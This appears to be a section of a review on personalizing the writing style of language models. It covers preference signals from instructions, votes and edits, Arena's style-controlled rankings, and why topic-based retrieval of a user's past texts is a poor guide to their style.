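Instructions are the most direct evidence of how a person wants text written, but they often apply to only one text. They can also be ambiguous, since a person who asks for a shorter answer may want fewer facts or just the same facts in fewer words. Some preferences come up only in passing, as in one part of the test in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), where the user reveals a preference in a single sentence of a conversation about something else.

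What people say they value can also differ from what they reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people who had rated the importance of seven qualities, such as creativity and helpfulness, and then scored 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer scored an average of 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, although the survey did not mention length. People who prioritised a quality tended to favour models that other participants perceived as having it, but not answers that did better on a countable proxy for it, such as varied vocabulary for creativity.

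People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, while participants' priorities among the seven qualities did not predict that weight. Chen and colleagues detected requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer ones from 24%, but their rules probably caught only about a fifth of such requests.

### Separating a taste for style from a taste for better answers

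Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. It ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each one a strength β and estimates the strengths from the votes:

P(A beats B) = σ(β(A) − β(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the strengths are equal, each model has a 50% chance of winning. The strengths don't show whether a model wins because its answers are correct or because they are long and neatly formatted. In August 2024 LMSYS, the organisation that ran the site, therefore added style terms, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes:

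P(A beats B) = σ(β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and its γ measures how much that feature sways voters. For length, z is the difference in token counts divided by their sum, then rescaled to make the features comparable. Before rescaling, this ratio is 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens.

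Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. With these terms included, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and sentiment.

The same calculation can correct a mistaken impression of one person. Suppose Ruth compares models A and B forty times. A's answer is the shorter one in 30 comparisons and B's in the other ten. The votes are invented:

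| | A's answer shorter | B's answer shorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth chooses A | 24 | 2 | 26 |
| Ruth chooses B | 6 | 8 | 14 |

Without a style term, β(A) − β(B) = ln(26 / 14) = 0.62, so Ruth seems to find A's answers better. Now let z be 1 when A's answer is shorter and −1 when B's is. The two columns give two equations:

β(A) − β(B) + γ = ln(24 / 6) = 1.39

β(A) − β(B) − γ = ln(2 / 8) = −1.39

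The solution is β(A) − β(B) = 0 and γ = 1.39. Ruth chooses short answers 80% of the time whichever model wrote them, so her apparent preference for A's content is a preference for short answers. A system that didn't account for length would keep sending her to A even when A's answers were long.

The ten comparisons in which B was shorter make the separation possible. If A had been shorter every time, the votes would determine only the sum of β(A) − β(B) and γ. Wibisono and Wang need the same condition, that any content can occur with any style.

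The method can also err in the other direction. Explaining the reasoning may make an answer both longer and better, and the length term will then include some of the effect of quality. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and proposes randomised trials. Arena acknowledges the same problem with sentiment, since better answers may also have a more positive tone.

### Fitting the style terms for one person

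The most direct way to personalize the model would be to estimate every γ separately for each user, but few users cast enough votes. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, instead used 115,396 Arena votes to estimate how tastes vary across the population. Their model has thirteen style features and a separate term for accuracy, which a language model scored from 0 to 10. The accuracy term partly separates the effect of an answer's length from the effect of its quality.

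The average user chose a fully accurate answer over an otherwise identical one scored 7 for accuracy only 57% of the time, but chose an answer one standard deviation longer 60% of the time. The average user slightly liked emoji and tables, but an estimated 46% of users disliked emoji and 42% preferred an answer without a table. Only 9% preferred shorter answers.

These figures allow a rough calculation of how many votes a personal estimate needs. Before a new user has voted, the best guess is the population average, and its weight is 1 divided by the variance of the taste across users. Tastes for length have a standard deviation of 0.30, so the average has a weight of 1 / 0.30² = 11.1. A vote between two answers that differ by one unit of a feature adds a weight of about p(1 − p), where p is the chance of choosing the answer with more of it. Each vote between answers one standard deviation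 apart in length adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the user's own choices count as much as the average after about 46 such votes.

Tastes for emoji vary much more, with a standard deviation of 0.99, so about four votes are enough if only one answer in each pair has emoji. Since 11% of answers contain emoji, it might take about twenty ordinary votes to collect four such pairs. A system could therefore learn quite soon that someone hates emoji, but would take much longer to learn that they like slightly shorter answers than most people do.

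Fradkin and colleagues also simulated a system that learns a user's tastes from votes and chooses among ten models' answers. After forty votes, the system had closed 58% of the gap between choosing from the prompt alone and choosing with the user's tastes also known. But the simulated users had fixed tastes and voted exactly according to the model's assumptions. The estimates also treat every vote as independent, so some of the apparent disagreement between users may come from the same people wanting different things on different occasions.

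Results from real people are less encouraging. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much weight participants gave to length, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate those weights well. Personal information improved the prediction of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of what everybody likes.

### Inferring preferences from a profile

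When a user has cast few votes, a system might infer their preferences from what else it knows about them, including how they write. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked language models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes. The individual rankings had an average correlation with the global ranking of only 0.04 using Bradley-Terry strengths, and 0.43 using Elo, a rating system from chess that adjusts the scores a little after every vote.

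Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a global ranking misleads most users, but noise could explain much of the result. With 25 votes spread over 20 models, each model appears in two or three comparisons on average, and a model that wins all of them can get an arbitrarily high Bradley-Terry strength. Elo limits how far one vote can move a score, which may be why its rankings look more normal. Splitting each user's votes in two and comparing the resulting rankings would show how much of the disagreement is stable.

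The researchers also profiled the users' queries by topic and style. The topic profile was a user's average mix of ten topics. The style profile came from LISA, an embedding whose 768 numbers each correspond to a named trait, such as correct capitalisation. A neural network given both profiles predicted a user's Elo scores with 35% less error, and Bradley-Terry strengths with 12% less error, than assigning everyone the average.

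This is weak evidence that writing habits predict preferences. The test covered only 18 users, and the researchers chose the network's design by its results on those same users. Because the network received topic and style together, the whole improvement might have come from topic. For example, someone who mostly asks for code may favour the models that write the best code. Also, a user who types fragments without articles presumably doesn't want replies written the same way.

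*VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder inference, in which a user's history contains clues about the person but nothing that resembles the preference. In one task, a system has to infer a personality trait from conversations about a user's work and leisure, then comfort the user after a distressing event, using a way of handling emotions that suits the trait. In the other task, it judges whether the user's job matches their interests. Language models wrote the 12,239 dialogues for 3,504 invented people, 128 of whom formed a manually checked test set. The table shows each method's average over six language models.

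| Information about the user | Right emotional strategy (%) | Right judgement of job and interests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 50.0 |
| Whole history in the prompt | 18.4 | 60.8 |
| Summary of the user | 24.2 | 62.2 |
| Passages similar in meaning to the query | 22.7 | 55.7 |
| Further training on other users' data | 18.0 | 84.0 |

Further training produced the replies closest in wording to the reference replies, but those replies used the right strategy less often than replies written without any information about the user. When the researchers explicitly stated the preferred strategy in the history, the trained models chose correctly every time. Telling the models the user's personality trait instead raised their accuracy only from about 18% to between 21% and 22%. The main difficulty was therefore inferring the preference from the trait.

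The benchmark assigns these preferences based on psychological research on how personality relates to coping, so no user expressed them. Jiang and colleagues warn that such patterns hold for populations and should not override what an individual says. The strategies also concern what kind of support to offer, which is at least partly a matter of content. Still, the results show that a system can use stated preferences perfectly but be poor at inferring unstated ones.

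### Learning from edits

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, introduced an early test of learning preferences from edits, called PRELUDE. An assistant summarises documents or writes emails from notes, and a user edits each result. The assistant's cost is the number of tokens the user inserts, deletes or replaces, and it should fall as the assistant learns. GPT-4 played the user, whose wanted style depended on the source of the document. Here are five of the nine sources:

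| Task and source | Purpose | Wanted style |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a news article | Explaining politics to children | Playful storytelling in short sentences |
| Summary of a Wikipedia page | Taking notes | Brief, parallel bullet points |
| Summary of a film review | Getting the main opinions quickly | Direct questions and answers |
| Email about a personal problem | Sharing news with friends | Short and chatty, with no closing |
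| Email about a research paper | Reporting to superiors | Structured and respectful, with a formal greeting |

The assistant never learns the source or the purpose. CIPHER, the method that Gao and colleagues proposed, works as follows:

1. An embedding turns the new document into a vector, and CIPHER finds the most similar earlier documents.
2. A language model merges the preferences it inferred for those documents into one description.
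3. The model writes the summary or email according to that description.
4. If the user changes very little, CIPHER stores the description with the document. Otherwise, the model compares the draft with the edited version, infers a preference that would explain the changes, and CIPHER stores that instead.

The next table gives the total cost over 200 documents, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
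|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for everything, updated after each edit | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Examples of past edits to similar documents | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, using five earlier documents | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

For summaries, a system that learned a single preference did worse than one that learned none. If it concludes from the Wikipedia pages that the user likes bullet points, it will also use them in the stories for children, where the user doesn't want them. CIPHER did much better because it chose which preference to apply based on the document.

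The design guarantees some of this advantage, because a document's source always determines the wanted style. A real person might summarise the same news article for a child and then for a manager, and CIPHER couldn't tell from the similarity of documents which style to use. The preferences it inferred were also often inaccurate. Its description was closest to the right source's preference in only 48% of summaries, compared with 20% for guessing. *PREDICT* (2024) criticises this measure because it cannot distinguish a partly correct preference from a fully correct one.

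GPT-4 is also an unusually diligent editor. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users who corrected everything they disliked with others who corrected only some of it. A system can treat the edited text as an example to imitate, or only as better than the draft. For summaries, imitation reduced later editing from 0.95 to 0.54 per token of the draft when the training edits were thorough, but only from 0.94 to 0.93 when they were partial. Treating the edited text only as better reduced later editing to 0.83 with partial edits, but increased it to 1.08 with thorough ones. What a system can learn from an edit therefore depends on how thorough the editor is.

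Real people seem to put less effort into editing than simulated users do. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with GPT-4o as the user and then with 30 people. Both the simulated users and the people edited summaries for a given audience, such as children watching television. With simulated users, two learning methods improved on the unpersonalized summaries after a single edit. With people, showing the model past edits produced no clear improvement. Keeping a running list of preferences did produce one, but all eight people in that group seemed mostly to cut sentences without rephrasing them. Gröner and Chiou suspect that fatigue explains the improvement.

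With only 30 people, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, and it left out CIPHER's search for similar documents. The way people edited is still informative. When someone only deletes sentences, we learn that the draft was too long or that those sentences were irrelevant, but almost nothing about how that person would have phrased the rest.

### Preferences that change with the situation

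The best argument for letting content guide style is that the same person can want different styles for different documents. PRELUDE may exaggerate how much the wanted style changes, but the commuter probably wants a formal complaint to the rail company and a casual text to the flatmate. A system that had learned one style for the commuter and ignored everything else would get one of the two wrong.

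Some preferences seem more stable than others. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) distinguishes topical preferences, which concern what a user prioritises in a given context, from behavioural ones such as tone, which are often stable across tasks. Fradkin and colleagues allow for both stability and change in each taste for style:

taste = population average + shift for this prompt + this user's deviation

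A user who usually likes detail may still want a short explanation today, and the prompt may show it. The advantage of a longer answer, for example, rose from 60% to 66% for some kinds of prompts. A system that chose answers by the prompt alone won 54% of simulated comparisons against always using the best single model, while one that also used information about the user won 65%. These figures suggest that lasting personal tastes matter a great deal, but the simulation assumed that these tastes last.

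The formula also gives everyone the same shift for the same prompt, so it can't describe someone who becomes more formal than most people when writing to a manager and less formal than most when writing to a friend. Describing such a person would require a separate term for each combination of person and situation, and even one stable preference for length can take dozens of votes to learn.

A system that writes for somebody should therefore not try to make style completely independent of content. The style a person wants should depend on the situation, including the reader and the purpose, and the topic is only a rough clue to the situation. If the commuter's next complaint is about a bus, they will probably want the same style even though the topic has changed.

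## How retrieval chooses a user's past texts

Most systems that write for somebody choose that person's past texts by topic, even though topic is only a rough clue to style, and leave the language model to work out the style. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, was first used to supply language models with facts. A factual answer needs a document on the right subject, but that document may be a poor sample of how somebody wants to write.

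### From the request to the prompt

Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *LongLaMP*, set out the version that many later studies follow:

1. A function turns the request into a search query by dropping the standard wording and keeping the specifics. For a scientific abstract, these are the title and some keywords.
2. A retriever scores every text in the user's history against the query.
3. The system puts the few texts with the highest scores into the prompt, followed by the request.
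4. The language model writes the new text.

Kumar and colleagues use only a few texts because long prompts are expensive and models make poor use of them.

LongLaMP's prompts give the model little guidance about what to take from the samples. According to *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (Patel, Kini and colleagues, 2026), the prompts for reviews and Reddit posts just say "Following the given patterns", which could refer to sentence rhythm, layout or the way a review expands on its summary. Only the prompt for abstracts mentions the user's style.

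Retrievers commonly use one of two scores. The older one, BM25, adds up contributions from the words that the query and the past text share:

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(w) × f(w, d) × (c + 1) / (f(w, d) + c × (1 − b + b × |d| / L))

The sum runs over the words w in the query q. f(w, d) is how often w occurs in the past text d, |d| is the length of that text, and L is the average length of the texts in the history. The constant c, often 1.2, controls how quickly repetitions stop adding to the score, and b, often 0.75, controls the correction for length. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight:

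IDF(w) = ln(1 + (N − n(w) + 0.5) / (n(w) + 0.5))

BM25 gives a word more weight when fewer texts in the user's history contain it. In a history of 50 emails, a word that occurs in only two, such as "bicycle", has a weight of 3.02, while a word that occurs in all 50, such as "the", has a weight of 0.01. BM25 therefore almost ignores the function words that stylometrists have used to identify writers since Mosteller and Wallace.

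The newer score compares embeddings. Contriever, a neural network built for search, turns the query and each past text into vectors, and the retriever takes their dot product:

s(q, d) = q · d = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

The dot product is the numerator of cosine similarity. Without the division by the vectors' lengths, a text with a longer vector can score higher than one with a shorter vector pointing in the same direction.

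### A note about a bicycle

Suppose Nadia asks an assistant to write a casual note to a friend about her new bicycle. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses invented vectors with two numbers, one for cycling and one for social life. The numbers in real embeddings have no such labels. The query vector, which represents Nadia's request, is (0.9, 0.3).

| Past text | Style | Vector | Score |
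|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to a shop about a bicycle's brakes | Formal | (0.9, 0.0) | 0.81 |
| Insurance claim for a stolen bicycle | Formal | (0.7, 0.1) | 0.66 |
| Email to a friend about a camping weekend | Chatty | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.33 |
| Email to a friend about a film | Chatty | (0.1, 0.6) | 0.27 |
| Email to her sister about dinner | Chatty | (0.0, 0.8) | 0.24 |

If the prompt has room for only two texts, the model gets two examples of how Nadia writes to companies and none of how she writes to friends.

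BM25 makes the same choice. If the complaint is of average length and contains the word "bicycle" three times, that word alone adds 4.74 to its score, while the chatty emails score almost nothing. The word "casual" in the request doesn't help, because people seldom use it in casual emails, and it is more likely to match a message about the office dress code.

The same ranking would work well for Nadia if she were writing to the shop again. Choosing by topic works when a person's topics correspond to their situations, as they did by design in the PRELUDE experiments.

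### The benchmarks that set the recipe

Two benchmarks made this pipeline standard. Salemi and colleagues introduced the first, LaMP, in 2023. *Understanding the Role of User Profile* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes six of its tasks. In three, the model writes a news headline, the title of a scholarly paper or a paraphrase of a tweet. In the other three, it predicts a researcher's citations, a user's tags for a film or a review's star rating. The outputs of these last three contain no prose that could show a style, so the user's history can help only by revealing their interests and opinions.

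LongLaMP extended the method to longer texts. The table gives averages for the version whose test users are not in the training data.

| Task | What the model receives | Length of the user's real text (tokens) | Past texts per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Subject and part of the email | 93 | 86 |
| Scientific abstract | Title and keywords | 144 | 120 |
| Product review | Product description, rating and summary | 305 | 34 |
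| Reddit post | Summary of the post | 263 | 50 |

A second version tests users who do appear in the training data, mostly on their latest texts. The emails come from a private collection, so many later studies leave them out.

Both benchmarks score a generated text by comparing it with what the user wrote. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words the two share, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both. LongLaMP also uses METEOR, which counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches. None of these scores separates overlap in writing habits from overlap in facts.

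Kumar and colleagues found that retrieval raised most scores, but by very different amounts. With the language model LLaMA-2, ROUGE-1 rose only from 0.277 to 0.287 for reviews but almost doubled for emails, from 0.177 to 0.349. For emails with retrieval, ROUGE-L was 86% of ROUGE-1, compared with between 48% and 56% for the other three tasks, so an unusually large share of the matching words came in the same order. This is possibly because people's emails repeat whole passages, such as signatures and standard notices. Reproducing a signature is useful, but it is little evidence that the model can write new sentences in the user's style.

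Kumar and colleagues also varied the number of past texts by task, choosing four for abstracts but only one for Reddit posts, where one scored best in preliminary tests. A model can learn from a single post what the user writes about, but not which features of the post recur in the user's other texts.

For reviews, the ranking depends partly on text the user didn't write. In Patel and colleagues' implementation, the vector for a past review also covers its rating, its summary and the product description. The query includes a product description too, so a past review can rank highly because two sellers described their products in similar terms.

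### Why relevance follows topic

Search systems use semantic embeddings because people looking for information want documents about the subject of their question. These embeddings capture style much less reliably, as the STEB tests showed.

A dot product can also find texts by the same author if the vectors are trained for that purpose, as they are in *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (Agarwal, Barry and colleagues, 2025). In one of the paper's examples, the query is a set of instructions for making a curtain tie-back, and the text to find is the same writer's news report on the earthquakes in Turkey and Syria. The other candidates include somebody else's instructions for making a rug, which a search engine should rank above the news report. Agarwal and colleagues consider BM25 and ordinary semantic embeddings unsuitable for this task because two texts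 by one writer may share almost no content words.

They also describe the usual way of training search systems as "fundamentally misaligned" with finding an author across genres. Many search systems have two stages. A fast retriever scores every document, then a slower reranker reads the query together with each of the best candidates and improves their order. Developers train the reranker by showing it the right document alongside wrong ones that the retriever ranked highly, which are therefore close to the query.

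For the curtain instructions, the wrong documents would be other people's craft instructions. Agarwal and colleagues found that such examples alone teach the reranker too little about authors. One likely reason is that the earthquake report is the only candidate on a different subject, so the reranker can find it by picking the text least like the query. They got the best results by adding random texts and texts close to the right answer, such as other people's news reports, which the reranker can't rule out by their similarity to the query. On two test collections, their complete system placed the right author in the first eight results more often than the previous best system, by 22.3 and 34.4 percentage points. It also used much larger language models, so the choice of training examples explains only part of the gain.

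The predecessor system comes from *Separating Style from Substance* (Fincke and Boschee, 2024), which compared two ways of choosing the pair of texts that represents each author in training. With random pairs, the system succeeded in 71.3% of searches within a genre and 31.1% of searches across genres. With the pair farthest apart in topic, the figures were 66.4% and 36.7%. The second version did better across genres even though it learned from only about half as many authors. The researchers had left out everyone whose texts were all too similar to one another. As in the STEB results, depending less on topic made the system worse at searches where topic helps.

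These results apply only partly to personalization, because both systems search for one author among thousands, whereas Nadia's assistant is given the author and has to choose among her texts. The results do show that a score trained to find relevant documents shouldn't be expected to find texts similar in style.

Replacing Contriever with a style embedding wouldn't solve the problem, because the request is not a sample of the style Nadia wants. She writes instructions to an assistant differently from notes to a friend, so the past text closest in style to her request might be her instructions to a plumber. A retriever that matches on style needs some other indication of the style she wants.

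### What the choice of texts contributes

The effect of choosing particular texts depends on how much a system gains from seeing any of the user's texts. Wu and colleagues separated these two effects on LaMP by giving a small language model one past item, chosen in one of four ways: at random from all users' items, by relevance from other people's items, at random from the user's own history, or by relevance from that history. When searching other people's items for relevance, they used a random pool about as large as an average user's history, so that this method had no advantage in size.

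Relevant items from other people improved results for film tags and scholarly titles, but gave worse results than using no item on the other four tasks. A random item from the user's own history did better than a relevant item from someone else on most tasks, and a relevant item from the user's history did best on almost all. Relevance therefore helped mainly when the item also came from the user.

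Each past item consists of an input, such as an article, and the user's response, such as the headline. Wu and colleagues found that the responses provide most of the benefit. Pairing them with the wrong inputs usually did little harm, but it did worsen results for star ratings, where a "4" means nothing without the review. Leaving out the inputs made room for more responses and raised the F1 score for film tags from 0.571 to 0.626. A system that can fit more of a user's responses into the prompt depends less on choosing the right ones. Wu and colleagues also found that items near the start of the prompt had more influence than later ones, so the order of the retrieved items can matter as well as the selection.

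This is good evidence that it matters whose texts the model sees, but it doesn't show that the benefit comes from style. A researcher's past titles tend to be about the same field as the next one, so even a randomly chosen past title reveals something about the topic.

*Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (Qiu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared selecting a user's past texts by relevance with selecting them by recency. A 32-billion-parameter language model wrote Amazon reviews after seeing past reviews by the same user, selected in one of four ways. The table shows the METEOR scores, and its top row is for a prompt without any past reviews.

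| Past reviews in the prompt | Books | Films and TV | CDs and vinyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1949 | 0.1666 | 0.1767 |
| Random | 0.2573 | 0.2125 | 0.2138 |
| BM25 | 0.2650 | 0.2123 | 0.2148 |
| Contriever | 0.2608 | 0.2128 | 0.2160 |
| Most recent | 0.2735 | 0.2142 | 0.2177 |

Choosing the user's most recent reviews gave the best results on all three metrics for all three kinds of product. Random choice came last in seven of those nine comparisons and narrowly beat BM25 in the other two. But most of the improvement came from having any reviews by the user. For films and TV, random reviews raised the score by 0.0459, and choosing the most recent ones added only 0.0017 more. The model's output varies from run to run, so a difference that small could easily disappear in a repeat. Recency helped most clearly for books, where the gain was 0.0162.

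Selecting a user's most recent reviews works well even though the selection doesn't depend on the request, so a rule can do well without matching topics. This doesn't show that recent reviews are better samples of style, because they may also be the closest in subject, as when someone reading a series reviews three volumes in a row.

Patel and colleagues found a more consistent advantage for relevance on LongLaMP. They compared using a user's four most relevant past texts with using four random ones, across three tasks, three language models and three metrics. Using the relevant texts gave a higher score in all 27 comparisons. The advantage was sometimes large. For reviews generated by Grok-4.1-Fast, METEOR rose from 0.250 with random texts to 0.290 with relevant ones.

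However, all 27 scores measure word overlap, and a past text on the same topic can supply the right words regardless of its style. A language model, GPT-5.4-nano, therefore also rated each output's style from 1 to 5, averaging its scores for vocabulary, syntax, tone, structure and formatting.

| Language model and task | No samples | Random samples | Relevant samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, abstracts | 2.80 | 3.04 | 3.12 |
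| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reviews | 2.00 | 2.24 | 2.26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Reddit posts | 1.82 | 1.81 | 1.86 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, abstracts | 2.99 | 3.08 | 3.27 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, reviews | 1.80 | 1.81 | 2.07 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, Reddit posts | 1.78 | 1.88 | 2.10 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, abstracts | 3.10 | 3.16 | 3.24 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, reviews | 2.15 | 2.29 | 2.34 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, Reddit posts | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.87 |

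Relevant samples gave higher scores than random ones in every row, by between 0.02 and 0.26. On average, random samples raised the style score by 0.10, and relevant ones raised it by another 0.11. By this measure, choosing relevant texts mattered about as much as having any texts at all, although both effects are small on a five-point scale.

Some of the second gain probably comes from content. The judge compared each output with the text the user really wrote, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that its style scores partly reflect similar content. In their detailed results, relevant samples also raised the score for covering the real text's content in all nine rows, by 0.14 on average, the same as the gain for vocabulary. The formatting score, which should depend least on the topic, rose by only 0.05 and fell in two rows. But the scores for tone and syntax rose by 0.14 and 0.11, which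 shared subject matter doesn't easily explain unless the judge gave higher scores for everything when the content matched.

Relevant texts could also be better samples of style. Someone may review novels and kettles differently, and a past kettle review shows how they review kettles. To separate this benefit from the benefit of borrowed content, researchers could compare relevant and random samples from the same register, and give a judge the user's other texts instead of the real answer. They could also include recent texts, which Patel and colleagues did not test.

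Ranking by relevance can also select near-duplicates. For one researcher in this study, two of the four retrieved abstracts were almost identical, so the model had little more than three samples from which to infer the researcher's habits.

Whether retrieval helps depends on the set-up. Kumar and colleagues found that four retrieved abstracts raised LLaMA-2's ROUGE-L from 0.192 to 0.219. In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the same task with the same size of LLaMA-2 and two retrieved abstracts, and the score fell slightly, from 0.206 to 0.204. They also used a compressed version of the model and a different way of choosing each word, so the number of abstracts may not explain the different result.

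### Ranking by style instead of meaning

Zhang and colleagues represent a user's style as a vector, derived from the difference between the user's texts and a language model's neutral versions of them. A retriever can then search for texts close to this vector instead of texts that match the request. In one example, the task is to write a headline for an article about keeping teenagers safe online. The table describes some of the user's past headlines and shows how far their ranking by closeness to the style vector can diverge from their ranking by Contriever's score.

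| Subject of the past headline | What follows the colon | Rank by style | Rank by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a nanny | "Tips for" and a topic | 1 | 16 |
| Fatal injuries in childhood | A promise of what parents should know | 2 | 14 |
| Safety in the summer | "Tips for" and a topic | 5 | 2 |
| Predators on the internet | An instruction with an exclamation mark | 8 | 1 |
| Bullying | Two instructions | 15 | 3 |

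The user's real headline was "Social Media Gone Awry: Tips for Teens to Stay Safe". It has the same form as the nanny headline, with a colon followed by "Tips for", and its subject is similar to that of the headline about internet predators. A retriever that chose two headlines by meaning would pick the one about predators and the one about summer safety. The summer safety headline is also fairly typical of the user's style.

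The example covers only one user, whom the researchers chose to illustrate their method, and the style ranking uses the vector that the method produced, so we can't use it to estimate how often the two rankings disagree. The headlines are all about protecting children, so the meaning ranking separates only narrow topics, and the difference between the rankings might be smaller or larger for somebody with more varied interests. The style ranking also partly reflects content, because "Tips for" fits an article that gives advice but would be odd above a report of a court case.

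A ranking based on one average style also selects the same texts for every request. If most of Nadia's emails are formal, the texts closest to her average will be formal too, and the assistant will choose them even for a note to a friend. Contriever's choices at least vary with her request, though they depend mainly on its subject, the bicycle.

### Retrievers trained on output quality

Another approach improves the retriever using feedback on what the language model writes. Zhang and colleagues credit Salemi and Zamani with introducing this method. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation with Collaborative Filtering for Personalized Text Generation*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2025) combine such feedback with collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products that similar customers bought. Their system, CFRAG, first finds users with similar histories, then searches those users'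 texts along with the user's own.

CFRAG scores a text d for a user u and a query q as follows:

S(u, q, d) = (1 − α) × S(q, d) + α × S(u, d)

S(q, d) is the usual match in meaning between the query and the text. S(u, d) compares the text with a vector that summarises the user's whole history, and α sets the balance between the two. A training procedure then adjusts the scores:

1. The system retrieves candidate texts by meaning alone.
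2. The language model answers the query once for each candidate, with only that candidate in the prompt.
3. A metric such as ROUGE compares each answer with the text the user really wrote.
4. The system turns these results into probabilities and trains the retriever to give higher scores to the candidates that led to better answers.

The probability for candidate d in the last step is

p(d) = exp(quality of the answer with d) / Σ exp(quality of the answer with each candidate)

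This is a sensible way to find texts that help, but it measures help only by the metric's score. Suppose Nadia's real note mentions the brakes and gears. Her formal complaint contains those words, and the note generated from it gets a ROUGE score of 0.30. The note generated from her email about camping sounds more like her but mentions fewer parts of the bicycle, so it scores 0.25. With only these two candidates, the complaint gets a probability of 51% and the email 49%, so training pushes the retriever slightly towards the complaint. A metric that measured style well could reverse this preference without any other change to the method.

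Shi and colleagues' example of the benefit is also about content. A user wants a headline for an article that refers to people as "she" and "his". The user's past texts suggest that "she" is Hillary Clinton, and texts by similar users show that "his" refers to Donald Trump. These details make the headline more accurate but are unrelated to how the user writes.

The term S(u, d) may not add the missing information about style, because training the user vector doesn't require it. CFRAG learns that vector by matching two altered versions of one person's history, with some texts removed, hidden or reordered, and distinguishing them from other people's histories. Recognising what somebody usually writes about may be enough to do this, as with the embeddings trained on author names.

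Even if S(u, d) did measure style, it would have the same weakness as the average style vector, because it depends on the user and the text but not on the request. Suppose it gives Nadia's camping email 0.7 and her two formal letters 0.3 each, and α is 0.6. With the earlier scores for meaning, the camping email gets 0.4 × 0.33 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.55 and the complaint gets 0.50, so the chatty email comes first for the note to her friend. If she then writes to the shop again, the query becomes (0.9, 0.0). The old complaint comes first with 0.50, but the camping email now comes second with 0.49, ahead of the insurance claim with 0.43. The same bonus that helped with the casual note therefore puts a chatty email in the prompt for a formal complaint.

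## What goes wrong when topic similarity stands in for style

Failures that come from choosing examples by topic have two steps. The retriever chooses a text that suits the subject but not the task, and the language model then carries something unsuitable from that text into its answer. For example, a chatty email in the prompt harms a formal complaint only if the model imitates its tone. Researchers have measured some of these failures from start to finish, but for others there is evidence only for each step separately.

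### The right topic in the wrong register

When Nadia asks for a casual note about her bicycle, the retriever picks her complaint and her insurance claim, and the model may then write to her friend as if to an insurer. The retriever's choice follows from how the scores work. *CURP* (Wang, Mou and colleagues, 2026), which compares how nine methods write for individual users of the LaMP benchmark, provides evidence that a model can copy the form of the texts it receives. One user's past headlines were all numbered lists, and the new article was about the rude things wedding guests say. Without any history, the model's headline contained "Wedding Woes". With past headlines in the prompt, it offered "8 Inappropriate", "8 Cringe-Worthy" or "10 Wedding" comments, depending on how the system had chosen those headlines. The numbered list was this user's usual form, but the model would presumably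 imitate a formal letter just as readily.

The usual benchmarks can't test the two steps together because each history contains only one kind of text. In LongLaMP, for example, a reviewer's history contains only reviews and a researcher's only abstracts. Wang and colleagues note that existing datasets lack histories that span several domains. So the wrong-register failure is an inference, though a well-supported one.

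A milder version of this problem occurs within a single kind of text, where even a sample on the right topic can be a poor guide to a particular stylistic choice. Patel and colleagues had a language model describe an author's style from the four past abstracts most relevant to a request, then compared the description with the abstract the author wrote. The four samples were impersonal, so the model advised against personal pronouns, but the author wrote "we propose" and "we derive". The model also predicted a closing claim about performance, but the author ended with applications. In another case, the model listed a fractional star rating as a fingerprint of a reviewer's style, but the reviewer left it out. These are single examples, and randomly chosen samples might have misled the model too.

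### Copying what is in the prompt

Wang and colleagues call their comparison a user study, but it examines outputs for six users from the benchmark and has no human participants. One of these users writes "u" for "you" in tweets. All three methods that put past tweets in the prompt also produced "u". This is the right result, but the model could have just copied it from phrases in the prompt such as "I told u already".

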